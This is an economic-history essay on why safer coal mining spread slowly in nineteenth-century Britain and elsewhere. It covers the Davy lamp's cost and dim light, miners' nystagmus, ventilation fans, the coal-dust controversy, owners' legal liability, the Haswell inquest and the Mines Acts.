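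In South Wales, deaths from explosions rose long after the lamp's invention. According to Quarterly Review's *Fire in the Hole*, the coalfield was largely free of explosions until 1845 but had lost 52 people to them by 1849. Most of its workings were still shallow in 1835, so miners may have reached gassier coal as the pits deepened. A national count of deaths after the lamp's invention would include these, whether or not a lamp was involved. Inquests there usually returned a verdict of accidental death and hardly ever examined the cause, so it is impossible to tell how many of the dead had been working by candlelight.

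## How cost, working habits and expert opinion slowed safer mining

In 1829 the simplest Davy lamp cost 5 or 6 shillings, and Buddle told the Lords that a collier could earn 5 shillings a day if there was work for him. A price of about one day's pay hardly explains why some owners were still lighting dangerous pits with candles in 1835, or why others kept unshielded Davys until 1886. The lamp's poor light was a bigger drawback than its price, and it mainly affected the miners. Habit also slowed safer mining, among engineers as well as miners, though some of what owners called habit was a sensible response to piecework or bad equipment. The main obstacle to action on coal dust was a scientific dispute.

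### The cost of a dim light

An owner who bought 300 lamps at 6 shillings each would have spent £90, compared with the estimated £20,000 that the explosion of 1806 cost Killingworth's owners. Lamps also needed oil, repairs and a keeper, but where they replaced steel mills, they saved the wages of the people who turned the mills. Where they replaced candles, they saved no such wages and gave the men less light. This difference may be one reason the gassiest collieries, which already used steel mills, adopted the lamp so quickly.

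Davy acknowledged a few complaints that lamps dimmed when coal dust clogged the gauze, and he recommended cleaning them with a brush. The problem was no better in 1866, when journalists from The Engineer reported that dust almost totally obscured the light after some hours in the pit. Colliers told the journalists they were surprised that nobody had improved the lamp. The Science Museum Group gives the light of one cased Davy as about a fifth of a standard candle, whereas a Marsaut with three gauzes gave about half a candle. In the early twentieth century, the average light on a coal face worked by flame safety lamps was roughly that of a single candle seven feet away, much dimmer than in pits that used candles.

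A dim light could soon cost a miner more than the price of the lamp. Assume that he earns 5 shillings, or 60 pence, a day by piecework, and that the lamp reduces the amount of coal he cuts by a tenth. He loses sixpence a day. The time it takes for his lost pay to equal the lamp's price is

days = price of lamp ÷ (daily pay × share of output lost)

which comes to 10 days for a lamp at 5 shillings and 12 days for one at 6. Over 250 working days he would lose £6 5s., more than twenty times the price of the lamp.

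The tenth is only an assumption, but the result does not depend much on it. When a Soviet coal face received fluorescent lighting in the twentieth century, production rose by 3.5 per cent. A loss of that size would equal the lamp's price in about a month, and a loss of 1 per cent would equal it in 100 to 120 days.

The owner also lost some coal, but he paid no piecework wages for coal that nobody cut. He could have shared the miner's loss by paying a higher rate wherever he required lamps. If he didn't, the miner bore more of the lamp's cost than the owner who bought it.

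A miner could also lose pay when his lamp went out. If he walked three miles to a lamp shop and three miles back, at three miles an hour, he would lose two hours. On the same pay, in a ten-hour day, that is a shilling, at least a sixth of the price of the lamp. Relighting the lamp on the spot lost him no pay, but it could cause an explosion if there was gas. Buddle's lamp keepers walked the workings with spare lamps at the owner's expense, which removed most of the temptation to relight.

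Roof falls gave miners a safety reason to want more light. Around the middle of the century, they killed about 371 British miners a year, one and a half times as many as explosions did. A miner who had never encountered firedamp in his pit could reasonably have thought a brighter flame was safer.

### Damage to the eyes

Working in dim light probably damaged miners' eyes as well. Miners' nystagmus made the eyeballs oscillate involuntarily, which blurred a man's sight and made still objects seem to move. According to *Progress of the Medical Sciences*, an 1891 medical review, Welsh miners who used safety lamps suffered from it much more than those who used candles, and pitmen had long blamed the Davy lamp for it.

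Doctors took longer to agree on the cause. Simeon Snell of Sheffield blamed colliers' cramped working position, while Tatham Thompson of Cardiff blamed the darkness. Ogilvy (1912), in *Ophthalmology*, describes a congress at which some coalfield doctors estimated that half of all colliers had the condition and others estimated three-quarters. In 1914 the Home Secretary told the Commons that insufficient light appeared to be the main cause, if not the only one (Hansard, 1914). New types of safety lamp then had to pass a brightness test. *Notes and Comments* (1922), a column in a health journal, reported that a Medical Research Council committee had unanimously blamed poor light, mainly from safety lamps. Disabling cases were rare where miners used open lights.

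Compensation records suggest that nystagmus was a large problem among British miners, but they are a poor measure of eye disease. *Parliament and the Professions* (1920) gives 5,992 compensated cases in 1914, including 3,218 continuing from earlier years. *Dirty, dark, dangerous* (Fishman, 2020) explains that from 1913 a miner could qualify even if his eyes did not oscillate. Doctors then diagnosed nystagmus in men with headaches, anxiety, insomnia and tremors, and new cases rose rapidly. American miners worked in similar or worse conditions, but doctors there rarely diagnosed it. Fishman attributes the difference to how the two countries treated injured workers.

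The disease could also make a safety lamp less useful for detecting gas. If poor light caused the disease, the lamp was gradually damaging the eyesight that men needed to detect gas with it. Snell tested 48 colliers from thirteen collieries and found that all had great difficulty seeing the "gas-cap", the change in a lamp's flame that reveals firedamp, unless there was a dangerous amount of gas. *The British Medical Association* (1908), a report of Snell's presidential address, adds that some deputies, the officials who checked workings for gas, had been fined for neglect when the real cause was their eyesight.

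Most of this evidence dates from the 1890s or later. Unless miners had already noticed the harm by the 1830s, it cannot help explain why they and the mine owners chose candles then.

### Expensive precautions

Owners had a much stronger financial reason to put off second shafts and fans than lamps. A second shaft gave the men another way out and could improve airflow. Buddle knew of several pits that had each cost more than £30,000 to sink, including the steam engine and other machinery. At 6 shillings each, that sum would have bought 100,000 lamps, nearly five for every worker at the Tyne and Wear collieries. A second shaft at an existing colliery might have cost less if it could share the first shaft's machinery, but it would still have been far more expensive than lamps.

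Good evidence about who bought fans comes from West Virginia, where state inspectors recorded how each mine got its air. The law required a certain amount of air for each miner but let the owner choose how to supply it. The share of mines with fans rose from 1 per cent in 1883 to 76 per cent in 1909. The table, based on records of 680 mines between 1898 and 1907, shows which kinds of mine had fans. It compares each mine's ventilation with its characteristics a year earlier, except for firedamp, which did not vary from year to year. Each comparison allows for the other characteristics listed.

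| Characteristic of the mine | Difference in the probability of having a fan |
|---|---|
| Firedamp present | 28 percentage points higher |
| Each explosion in the previous year | 14 points higher |
| Each additional 100 miners | About 13 points higher |
| More coal per underground worker | Higher |
| Larger share of coal cut by machine | Higher |
| Thicker seam | No clear difference |

Owners installed fans partly in response to danger. Size and productivity also mattered, since large mines needed more air and productive ones could more easily afford a fan. After installing one, mines had about two-thirds fewer explosions than otherwise expected.

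One West Virginia mine owner put the price of a fan at $8,000, more than twelve years' pay for a miner who cut coal by hand. Divided among 83 underground workers, the average for a mine in these records, the fan cost nearly eight weeks' pay per worker. A Davy lamp cost about one day's pay in 1829.

For many owners, a fan would not have paid for itself by preventing explosions. Restarting one mine after a large explosion cost an estimated $3,888, before any lawsuits. A gassy mine might have a 10 per cent chance of such an explosion each year, which is within the range these mines recorded. If a fan prevented two-thirds of these explosions, the owner could expect to save about $260 a year in restarting costs, or 3 per cent of the fan's price. In a mine without firedamp, where the chance might be 1.5 per cent, he would save less than $40. The calculation leaves out lost sales, damages and the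 benefits of better air, as well as the miners' lives, which an owner might not have to pay for.

Furnaces also had no moving parts, and until about the end of the nineteenth century fans were not always more efficient. Matching a fan to the airflow resistance of a particular mine's passages took engineering skill that many owners lacked. In 1901 an inspector complained that careless and ignorant installation had made many fans almost useless. Nine mines went back from fans to furnaces. Nearly all of these mines had no firedamp and no record of explosions. For a small, shallow mine with little gas, a furnace could be a reasonable choice.

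Cheaper precautions did not always spread faster. Expensive fans reached three-quarters of West Virginia's mines in 26 years, while some British owners went even longer without a cheap case for the Davy lamp. A fan could help a large mine produce more coal, just as the first Davy lamps had allowed owners to reopen abandoned workings, whereas the case only made an existing lamp safer. These few examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that owners were quickest to adopt precautions that also helped them produce more coal.

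### Custom among miners

The clearest examples of custom among miners are the contempt colliers in North Wales first showed for the lamp, and the habits of opening lamps for more light and relighting them where there might be gas. The Oldham leaflet, which the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines printed in 1842, asked colliers whether they had taken the lamp to work with the same indifference as a hammer or a candle. It also told them never to blame underlookers or viewers for enforcing the rules strictly. Courts could also punish careless use. The British Newspaper Archive cites a report of a miner jailed for three months for unlocking his lamp underground.

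Pay and equipment explain much of this behaviour. A man who opened a dim lamp could cut more coal, and one who relit his lamp in the workings avoided a long unpaid walk. If brighter lamps or paid walking time would have ended these practices, custom explains little about them. Custom better explains why a man kept opening his lamp when it gave him enough light and a keeper with a spare was nearby.

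A British inspector quoted by Murray and Silvestre often found men in great danger because nobody had propped the roof, although plenty of timber lay unused a few yards away. In most coalfields the collier had to set his own props, which took time away from cutting coal. In the north-east, by contrast, owners paid about one man in six to work on ventilation, timbering, roads and other jobs that kept the mine safe.

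Miners were sometimes more cautious than managers. At one Welsh colliery in the mid-nineteenth century, the manager dismissed two of the firemen who checked for gas, and the men stayed out for sixteen weeks because they were afraid to go down with the replacements. The manager later told a coroner that the dismissed firemen had been good at their job.

Blaming miners could save owners money. Stricter discipline was the remedy for accidents caused by rule-breaking, but accidents caused by lamps too dim to work by called for better lamps or higher pay. Mine owners in West Virginia similarly blamed explosions on careless miners, which drew attention away from costly safety equipment.

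The dispute over nystagmus took a similar course. By 1925 the condition accounted for more than 65 per cent of compensation cases for industrial disease, according to *Conceptualizing work-related mental distress in the British coalfields (c.1900–1950)*. The colliery owners' association funded research by the psychiatrist Edward Stern, who traced the condition to miners' childhoods and flawed personalities and described miners as often "dull and backward". A Medical Research Council report of 1932 found fewer cases where miners used electric lamps. *Relational Disability and Invisible Illness in Industrial Britain* notes that the report's conclusions nevertheless linked the condition with hysteria and malingering. The report reasonably criticised the loose definition of nystagmus, but a psychological explanation also gave owners less reason to pay for better lighting.

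Some of the blame placed on miners was fair. A miner who opened his lamp in air he knew might explode, as Moody did at Harraton in 1817, endangered everyone in the pit. But his pay and the lamp's dim light could still explain why he was tempted to open it, and a rule against opening lamps changed neither.

### Custom among managers and engineers

Managers and engineers did not lose pay by working under a dim lamp, so their reluctance to change needs other explanations. One was lack of interest. An inventor in Birmingham exhibited a device to stop cages falling down mine shafts. People from almost every profession reportedly came to see it, but no coal owners or mine managers did, even though shaft accidents killed nearly as many miners as explosions did at the time.

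Loyalty to familiar machines also slowed the adoption of better ones. Théophile Guibal, a Frenchman who taught mining in Belgium, designed the most popular mine fan of the late nineteenth century. British mines had installed about 200 Guibal fans by 1876. The later Capell fan, from Britain, was smaller and far more efficient, but it was slow to replace the Guibal. Murray and Silvestre found no obvious technical reason for this and concluded that engineers could not believe anyone had improved on the Guibal.

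Some owners had a sensible reason to wait before replacing their Guibal fans. The fans could be huge, and one at Hilda colliery in South Shields measured 50 feet by 12. An owner might well have kept a working fan that size until it wore out. New orders for Guibals after the Capell had proved itself would be better evidence of misplaced loyalty than old Guibals still running.

### The dispute over coal dust

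Many dry mines were full of coal dust, which can explode when it hangs in the air. Owners could water the dust, use smaller blasting charges, and avoid connecting one pit to another. But they had little reason to do any of this while experts told them that dust was harmless.

After the Haswell explosion of 1844, Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell found crusts of half-burnt coal dust on the timbers. They concluded that burning firedamp had stirred up the dust and set it alight, which made the explosion much larger. Buddle had described burning dust in a similar way after an explosion at Wallsend in 1803. Murray and Silvestre (2021), in *How Does It Explode?*, found that researchers ignored both accounts for decades. In 1876 William Galloway, a mine inspector (not the historian Robert Galloway), told the Royal Society that British studies hardly ever mentioned coal dust.

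Galloway had begun by adapting a lamp-testing apparatus at Llwynypia, a gassy colliery in South Wales. A blower supplied real firedamp, and a hopper dropped coal dust into the current. He found the mixture of air, dust and a little firedamp only "somewhat explosive". While investigating an accident at a new mine in Pontypridd, he tried to find out how little gas an explosion required. On a Sunday, when the mine was closed, he persuaded the operator to damp down the ventilating furnace and cover a shaft with canvas. From the results, he calculated that, with normal ventilation, the air at the time of the accident had contained only 0.5 to 0.75 per cent gas, far too little to explode without dust.

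After an explosion at Penygraig colliery in 1880, Galloway went further and argued that a blown-out shot, a blasting charge that fired back into the passage instead of breaking the coal, could ignite dust without any firedamp.

Most mining engineers disagreed. Frederick Abel, a chemist and authority on explosives, tested dust from Seaham colliery, where an explosion had killed 164 people in 1880, and found only slight effects. If coal dust could explode by itself, he objected, "every colliery would have been wrecked long ago". His objection was reasonable, because dust is dangerous only under certain conditions. Experiments in Durham in the 1870s had shown that a blast easily ignited dust in the air but often failed to ignite dust on the floor, even close by. Tests in small laboratory chambers were also a poor guide to explosions in a mine, with its long passages and large blasting charges.

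In the mid-1880s Prussian engineers built an experimental gallery that reproduced the conditions of a real mine but let them control the air and dust. They found that the flame from a blast grew longer as they laid dust further along the floor. Later Austrian tests in experimental mines, which used larger charges, ignited every kind of dust tested. British law recognized the danger of dust in 1887, and by 1890 Abel had accepted that it was serious. In 1894, however, a Royal Commission still thought that explosions of dust alone would be rare.

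In 1882 Ernest Mallard and Henry Le Chatelier, who both taught at the national mining school in Paris, reviewed 39 accidents that other investigators had attributed to coal dust. They also reviewed nine reports of experiments and did their own. They concluded that dust was not a plausible cause of any important accident. Their main argument was that a safety lamp could not detect less than about 2 per cent firedamp, so there might have been gas that nobody had noticed. Nobody could disprove this with the lamps of the time, and it could account for almost any explosion, even one in 1874 in a part of a mine at Campagnac where workers had never found gas.

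The disagreement continued even as instruments improved. By 1893 the inventor Frank Clowes had a lamp that could detect as little as 0.2 per cent firedamp, so researchers could test dust with almost no gas present. But the French view had strong institutional support. Mallard and Le Chatelier sat on the national firedamp commission, which set regulations for mines, and their school supplied the state's inspectors. Between 1882 and 1901 the leading French mining journal published 38 articles on firedamp and four on coal dust.

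French research on firedamp also led to safer explosives and better gas detectors, and fatal explosions were relatively rare in France between 1892 and 1905. That record made the doctrine look sound. Yet in 1890 an explosion had killed 44 miners at La Machine, a mine without firedamp. The investigating engineer blamed coal dust, but Le Chatelier replied that dust never caused explosions by itself.

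On 10 March 1906 an explosion at the Courrières colliery in northern France killed about 1,100 people. Many of the miners used naked lights, because tests had found no firedamp. By the most widely accepted account, two brothers were removing an unexploded blasting charge when one of them struck the detonator, and the blast ignited coal dust. The official report concluded that burning dust had carried the explosion through the mine, where the company had connected the pits for transport and ventilation. The explosion destroyed 110 kilometres of passages. Within months, French mine owners had turned a small test pit at Liévin into a research station, and its first task was to test dust from mines throughout the country.

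It is fairer to count the delay from the Prussian commission's final report of 1887, nineteen years before the Courrières disaster, than from Faraday and Lyell's report of 1844, 62 years before it. For about forty of those 62 years, the evidence was too uncertain to say that owners knew of the danger. Even after 1887, a French owner who ignored dust was following his own country's experts. Their view also suited him, since it let him connect his pits and use powerful explosives wherever tests found no gas. Le Chatelier never gave up that view. At the end of 1906, introducing a British report that blamed dust for the disaster, he wrote that the disaster's primary cause was still a mystery.

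## How liability, competition and weak law affected coal owners

How much a coal owner spent on safety depended partly on what an explosion would cost him. It could wreck his pit, but for most of the nineteenth century the law rarely made him compensate the families of the dead. Parliament was also slow to require safety measures. It set no standard for ventilation until 1855, and the first Act to require lamps that were safe in moving air took effect in 1888. There is much less evidence that competition between collieries delayed safer mining.

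### Who paid when miners died

Until 1846 the common law gave a family no claim to damages for a death, however careless the person who caused it. An Act of that year let dependants sue if the dead man could have sued had he lived. A miner usually could not have, because under the doctrine of common employment a worker could not sue his employer over an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. Judges developed the doctrine from *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Priestley, who worked for a butcher named Fowler, broke his thigh when an overloaded van collapsed under him. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award, partly because a servant could refuse work he thought dangerous.

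The courts counted almost everyone in a colliery as a fellow worker. *Wilson v Merry and Cunningham* (1868) concerned a Scottish miner who died in a firedamp explosion after the underground manager put up a scaffold that obstructed the ventilation. The House of Lords held that the manager was the dead man's fellow worker, so the owners were not liable. An owner who chose his manager with care and gave him adequate equipment faced little risk of liability.

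Wages reflect danger only if miners know how dangerous a pit is and can leave it. Defenders of the doctrine could argue that owners paid for danger in advance, through higher wages in dangerous pits, but miners in the north-east generally signed bonds that tied them to one colliery for a year. When they went on strike in 1844, one of their demands was a six-month bond.

The Employers' Liability Act 1880 let workers sue over defective equipment and negligent supervisors, but limited damages to three years' earnings. Employers could ask workers to sign these rights away, and in 1882 a court upheld such an agreement against the widow of one of the Earl of Dudley's miners. The Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 made employers in mining and other dangerous industries pay compensation whether or not they were at fault. A family that had depended wholly on a dead miner received three years of his earnings,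 with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300.

For an owner who cared only about money, a precaution was worth buying if

yearly cost < reduction in yearly chance of an explosion × (damage to the pit + compensation owed)

Suppose a precaution costs £300 a year and reduces the annual chance of an explosion by one percentage point. If an explosion would do £20,000 of damage, roughly the loss at Killingworth in 1806, the precaution saves the owner an average of £200 a year, so he turns it down. If he would also owe £200 for each of 95 dead, it saves him £390 a year, so he buys it. Lamps were cheap enough to be worth buying even without liability. The lack of liability therefore helps explain why owners put off expensive ventilation and second shafts more than it explains why any of them went without lamps.

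Even the 1897 payments were small compared with the value of the coal. Figures in Murray and Silvestre imply about 4.4 deaths per million tons in Great Britain in 1903. At £300 each, compensation for those deaths would have cost less than a third of a penny a ton, or just over a penny at the 1854 death rate. Compensation for non-fatal injuries, which were far more common, would have added to both figures.

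### What an explosion cost the owner

Owners had a financial reason to prevent explosions. A pit that had cost £30,000 to sink earned nothing while it was closed. If it stood idle for 117 days, as Felling did in 1812, interest on that sum alone would come to about £480 at 5 per cent. Fire was worse, because the usual remedy was to flood the mine and then pump it out. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords in 1849 that a recent fire had stopped all work at a mine near Manchester. An owner who could not insure his workings bore such losses himself.

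But the owner's loss was not proportional to the number of deaths. Boyd's averages for the 1850s are 82 fatal explosions a year, killing 244 people, and 361 fatal roof falls, killing 377. The owner might lose only a few hours' work when a fall killed one man. Protecting his property therefore gave him a reason to prevent explosions, but hardly any reason to prevent roof falls, which killed most often.

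### Inquests and press silence

Coroners in the north-east did not routinely hold inquests on miners before 1813, and local newspapers said little about explosions. In 1767 the *Newcastle Journal* said that it had been "requested to take no particular notice of these things" and dropped the subject. The lack of public information protected owners' reputations, but it made it harder for miners to judge which pits were dangerous and for other owners to learn from accidents.

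Inquests became common after 1814, but they seldom found an owner at fault. In August 1849 an explosion at Letty Shenkin colliery in South Wales led to a four-day inquiry. According to Boyd, the mine was very inefficiently managed but no worse than the average for its district, so the verdict was accidental death. By that standard, an owner was less to blame for neglecting a precaution if many other owners neglected it too.

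Warnings could be on record and still have no legal consequences. In 1852 a government inspector, Herbert Mackworth, cautioned the owners of Cymmer colliery, also in South Wales, about its ventilation. The colliery disregarded further suggestions he made over the next few years. In July 1856 an explosion there killed 114 people. The inquest heard that the manager seldom went underground and left the pit to an illiterate overman. This time the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against the manager, the overman and the firemen, but did not name the owners. A higher court acquitted all the accused on technical grounds.

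### Haswell, 1844

In 1844 some 40,000 northern miners went on strike for about five months. The owners evicted them from colliery cottages, hired replacements and won. On 28 September, shortly after the strike, an explosion in the Little Pit at Haswell, one of County Durham's largest collieries, killed 95 men and boys. The Northern Mine Research Society's *Haswell Colliery Explosion Haswell 1844* attributes 14 of the deaths to the explosion itself. The other 81 suffocated because the blast had knocked down the brick walls that directed fresh air through the workings.

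The inquest opened two days later at the Railway Inn, before a jury of farmers and shopkeepers. William Roberts, a lawyer who worked for the miners' union, represented the families. He asked for Matthias Dunn, a respected viewer, to examine the pit on their behalf, but the coroner would not enforce the request. Roberts then asked for a two-day adjournment so that somebody could attend for the government, which the coroner also refused. When the inquest later adjourned for a week, Roberts travelled to Brighton and asked the Prime Minister, Robert Peel, to send independent experts. James thinks the publicity left Peel little choice.

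The Home Office chose Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell. Phillipps, the department's senior official, wrote to the coroner that the Select Committee of 1835 had suggested sending experts to such inquests (*Samuel March Phillipps to Thomas Christopher Maynard 7 October 1844*). According to James, the government had not acted on the suggestion in the nine years since.

Faraday and Lyell attended the inquest on two days and spent eight hours in the mine. Stutchbury, a viewer with no connection to the northern pits, went with them. James recounts that the lax precautions appalled Faraday, who found himself sitting on a bag of gunpowder while a naked candle was burning. The jury nevertheless found the deaths accidental and, at the coroner's suggestion, added that nobody was to blame. Lyell and Faraday told the Home Office that they fully agreed and that the owners and managers were blameless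 on this occasion.

James considers the verdict important because it meant that the owners would not have to compensate the families. But in 1844 the common law gave the families no claim to compensation, regardless of the verdict. A finding of blame could have led to a prosecution, or shamed the owners into paying. Instead the families relied on a relief fund, which raised about £4,400, or about £46 for each person who died.

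Although Faraday and Lyell blamed nobody, they wrote a report on preventing explosions. They thought the gas had come from a goaf, the space left after miners remove the coal and let the roof fall. They proposed an iron pipe to draw gas out of the goaf and into the air leaving the mine. They also recommended better education for miners, which they expected to do more good than any parliamentary inspection. *Charles Lyell to Faraday 19 October 1844* describes an MP who was "horrified at the idea of any legislative interference". On 21 October, Faraday and Lyell assured the Home Office that their remedy was "practically & immediately available" and that a general examination of collieries could wait.

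The Home Secretary, James Graham, called the suggestions most valuable and hoped that owners would act on them, but he did not propose to make them do so. The northern owners' trade committee replied that the pipe would be too expensive and would not work. Haswell had fourteen goaves, and nobody could reach some parts of them. At least ten of the eleven other great explosions in Northumberland and Durham over fourteen years had nothing to do with a goaf.

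In *Faraday and Charles Lyell to Samuel March Phillipps 27 March 1845*, Faraday and Lyell replied that wooden ducts could replace the iron pipe. They estimated that 238 yards of duct, enough to reach the place where the explosion began, would cost at most £75, and that 546 yards, enough for all four goaves in the Little Pit, would cost about £136. The pit employed about a hundred people, so the larger sum was roughly 27 shillings per worker, less than a week's pay for a collier earning 5 shillings a day.

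The owners' other objection was stronger. Faraday and Lyell admitted that their first plan, if followed literally, was "very probably impracticable", and they accepted that goaves seemed to cause few explosions. Nobody had shown that the duct would work in a mine, so owners who declined to install it were not delaying a known and available safety measure. But the two men had asked only for a trial in some convenient place, and no law required owners to run one.

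In March 1845, 3,000 Durham colliers petitioned the Commons about bad ventilation. According to Hansard, they wanted inspectors with no local interest. Graham replied that he had sent the Haswell report to the coal counties, had received the owners' objections and was giving the subject his anxious attention. The government then tabled the report on the day that a bitterly contested bill to fund Maynooth, a Catholic seminary in Ireland, had its second reading. James says the timing smothered the report. The owners already knew what it said and had written a reply, but the timing helped the government avoid a debate about who should pay for safer mines.

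### Could the owners' cartel have agreed on safety?

Competition can discourage safety even among well-meaning owners. If one colliery spends an extra sixpence a ton on ventilation and its rivals do not, they can undercut it. An agreement that bound them all would remove the problem. The coal owners of Northumberland and Durham had the means to make one, because they ran a cartel called the Limitation of the Vend, which operated with interruptions from 1771 to 1845. It kept up the price of coal by giving each colliery a quota and fining those that exceeded it.

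There is no evidence that the coal owners used their cartel to set a safety standard. They agreed on quotas, and in principle could also have agreed that every gassy pit would use lamps or have two shafts. They could have recovered some of the cost through higher prices, although competition from other districts limited how much they could raise them. The owners did act together on other matters. In 1817 a group of them gave Davy silver plate worth £2,500, enough to buy more than 8,000 lamps at 6 shillings each, and in 1845 they produced a joint reply to Faraday and Lyell.

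There is also no good evidence that rivalry between owners delayed the adoption of safety devices. In 1854 an inspector blamed a rise in accidents in some districts on brisk trade, which he said led owners to push work beyond safe limits. An owner with no competitors could have faced the same pressure to meet demand. In parts of the Midlands, owners left contractors to run the pits and paid them an agreed price per ton of coal. This arrangement, rather than rivalry, gave contractors a reason to economize on safety.

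Several leading viewers told a House of Lords committee in 1849 that good ventilation saved money. George Elliot, a Durham viewer, called plenty of air the cheapest way to work a mine safely. Another witness said good ventilation preserved the timber and the men's health. If they were right, competition should have rewarded owners who ventilated their mines well. No owner in this evidence says he put off a precaution because a rival would undercut him.

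The cartel's district had fewer explosion deaths per ton of coal than the rest of the country, as one would expect if competition made mines more dangerous. But northern mines were also larger. Boyd gives typical leases of 500 to 2,000 acres in the north, compared with 25 to 250 in Lancashire and Wales and often only 10 to 20 in Staffordshire. A large colliery could spread the cost of a shaft or a skilled viewer over much more coal. A better test would compare northern collieries' spending on safety before and after the cartel collapsed in 1845.

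### What the mines Acts required

Parliament could have set rules for every owner in the country, but for decades it required very little of them. In 1847 the radical MP Thomas Duncombe introduced a bill making it a felony to use naked lights or blasting powder where firedamp was known to exist. Owners would have been responsible even for lights used without their knowledge. The Commons rejected the bill by 33 votes to 23. The table shows what the main Acts required.

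| Act | Lamps | Ventilation | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | Nothing | Nothing | One inspector, who reported on the mining population and had instructions not to go underground |
| 1850 | Nothing | Nothing | Inspectors could enter any colliery, point out dangers and report an owner who did not remedy them |
| 1855 | No general rule; left to each colliery's special rules | Enough to make gases harmless "under ordinary circumstances" | Inspectors could give notice of broken rules, with fines to follow |
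| 1860 | Where a colliery required safety lamps, an authorized person had to examine and lock them | Much the same standard | Inspection became permanent; owners reported deaths directly to inspectors |
| 1872 | Only locked safety lamps in workings approaching a likely accumulation of gas | Adequate ventilation at all times | Most mines needed a certificated manager; miners could appoint two of their number to inspect |
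| 1887 | Lamps had to be safe in the air current where men used them, even if it was explosive | As before, with monthly measurement of the air | Continued the system of 1872 |
| 1911 | Officially approved lamps wherever the air leaving a district normally held more than 0.5 per cent firedamp | At least 19 per cent oxygen and at most 1.25 per cent carbon dioxide | Officials who tested for gas had to prove their eyesight and skill |

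The Act of 1850 passed with little opposition, though the Marquis of Londonderry, a leading coal owner, called it the most mischievous and unjust measure imaginable. The Home Office told the first four inspectors that their duties did not include enforcing any particular method of ventilation. England and Wales had about 1,200 collieries, or 300 for each inspector, and in practice inspectors visited a colliery only after a fatal accident. They also struggled to get convictions from county magistrates.

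Owners helped to write the Act of 1855. In April 1854, 49 owners' representatives met six inspectors and four workmen's delegates in London to draft safety rules, and Parliament based the Act mainly on their resolutions. Boyd called the Act "a master's measure". An owner who broke the rules risked a fine of up to £5, plus £1 a day if he ignored an inspector's notice, while a miner who broke his colliery's special rules could go to prison for three months.

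Each colliery drew up its own special rules, subject to the Home Secretary's approval, though many shared a code. The Northern Mine Research Society's *General Rules of the Colliery from the Mines Inspectors Report 1855* (2020) reprints one such code for Lancashire, Cheshire and North Wales. One inspector found that some owners had drafted rules to punish colliers for missing church or for coming to work unshaven on Monday.

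The general rules were vague. The ventilation rule of 1855, reproduced in Mining Villages' *Colliery Rules*, required working places to be fit for work only "under ordinary circumstances", so an owner could argue that a sudden outburst of gas was not ordinary. The 1887 version, in the Irish Statute Book, omits that phrase, but by then all the general rules applied only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Charles Fenwick, a miners' MP, tried to remove these words, and Hansard records his complaint that similar wording in the Act of 1872 had caused much contention.

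A respectable argument for leaving the rules vague was that Parliament might require the wrong equipment. In 1852 a Commons committee unanimously declared the steam jet the most powerful and least expensive way to ventilate a mine. Inspectors then examined Seaton Delaval, the colliery whose results had impressed the committee, and found that heat from underground boiler fires was producing most of the airflow. Two years later another committee preferred the furnace. If the first committee's advice had become law, owners would have had to install an inferior system.

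Official advice on lamps was no more reliable. In about 1850 a government commissioner, Professor Phillips, reported that most northern collieries were ordinarily safe with candles in the "whole" mine, where miners had not yet begun to remove the pillars. Yet his own list of fourteen explosions since the introduction of safety lamps included thirteen in such places. This record gave him little reason to call candles safe there, although their presence does not prove that they caused all thirteen explosions.

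The second shaft is a clearer case of delay by Parliament. In 1845 the geologist David Ansted warned of the danger of relying on one shaft, and in the same year Playfair condemned the practice after an explosion at Jarrow. Another commissioner, Blackwell, repeated the warning in about 1850. In January 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley, in Northumberland, broke and blocked the colliery's only shaft, and 204 men and boys died below. Parliament required a second outlet that year but gave existing mines until 1865. Cost is a likely reason for the seventeen-year delay, because the danger of a single shaft was obvious without new inventions or experiments.

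The law on lamps that failed in moving air came even later. According to the Irish Statute Book, the *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887* took effect on 1 January 1888. That was more than sixteen months after the explosion at Woodend and almost thirty-seven years after Belgium made the Mueseler lamp compulsory.

### Did inspection save lives?

The historian Oliver MacDonagh credited inspectors with much of the improvement in mine safety. In Murray and Silvestre's summary, he argued that inspectors could prevent explosions but had little influence over roof falls, and that deaths from explosions fell while deaths from roof falls rose. Murray and Silvestre argue instead that lamps, fans and safer explosives were an important and neglected cause of the improvement.

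Boyd's figures for Great Britain allow a partial check. The rates in the table are his annual death counts divided by the number of people employed.

| Deaths a year per 10,000 people employed | Explosions | Roof falls | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851–60 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 40.7 |
| 1861–70 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 33.3 |
| 1871–75 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

Roof falls' share of deaths rose from 37.6 to 41 per cent. But each worker's risk of dying in one fell by more than a third, so MacDonagh's contrast between the two kinds of accident is weaker than it looks. The last row somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because from 1873 the figures also cover ironstone, shale and fireclay mines. Explosions declined faster than roof falls, as MacDonagh's argument would predict, but better lamps and ventilation would have had the same effect, so this difference cannot settle the dispute.

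Murray and Silvestre also rely on timing. Following an earlier writer, H. S. Jevons, they date effective inspection from the Act of 1872 and note that most of the improvement in the overall death rate came before it. They add that death rates rose in the first few years after the Act. In Boyd's figures, the rate fell from 25.4 per 10,000 in 1872 to 19.6 in 1874, then rose to 23.2 in 1875, when explosions killed 288 people. A few bad explosions could reverse the trend in a single year, so such a short period is weak evidence for either side.

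Murray and Silvestre tested the effect of equipment using official statistics that the American government collected in 1905. They had 54 annual observations, 20 for France and 34 for Prussia. They compared deaths per 10,000 workers with the number of ventilating fans, allowing for coal output, coal prices and the general trend over time. They also distinguished the years after two legal changes, a French law of 1884 that made it easier for miners to form unions and a Prussian law of 1892 that required closer inspection.

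Fans were linked to fewer deaths from explosions, but some of the results suggest that inspection also reduced deaths. When Murray and Silvestre compared year-to-year changes, they found that deaths of every kind fell after the Prussian law. The French results were inconsistent, perhaps because unions formed first in the most dangerous mines.

The study has serious limits as evidence about Britain. It could not include Britain because there were no comparable British counts of fans. Its Prussian fan figures cover only the Ruhr, while its death figures cover all of Prussia. In the year-to-year comparisons, all the factors together explained at most a tenth of the variation in deaths from explosions. The study also did not estimate how much of the long fall in deaths was due to equipment.

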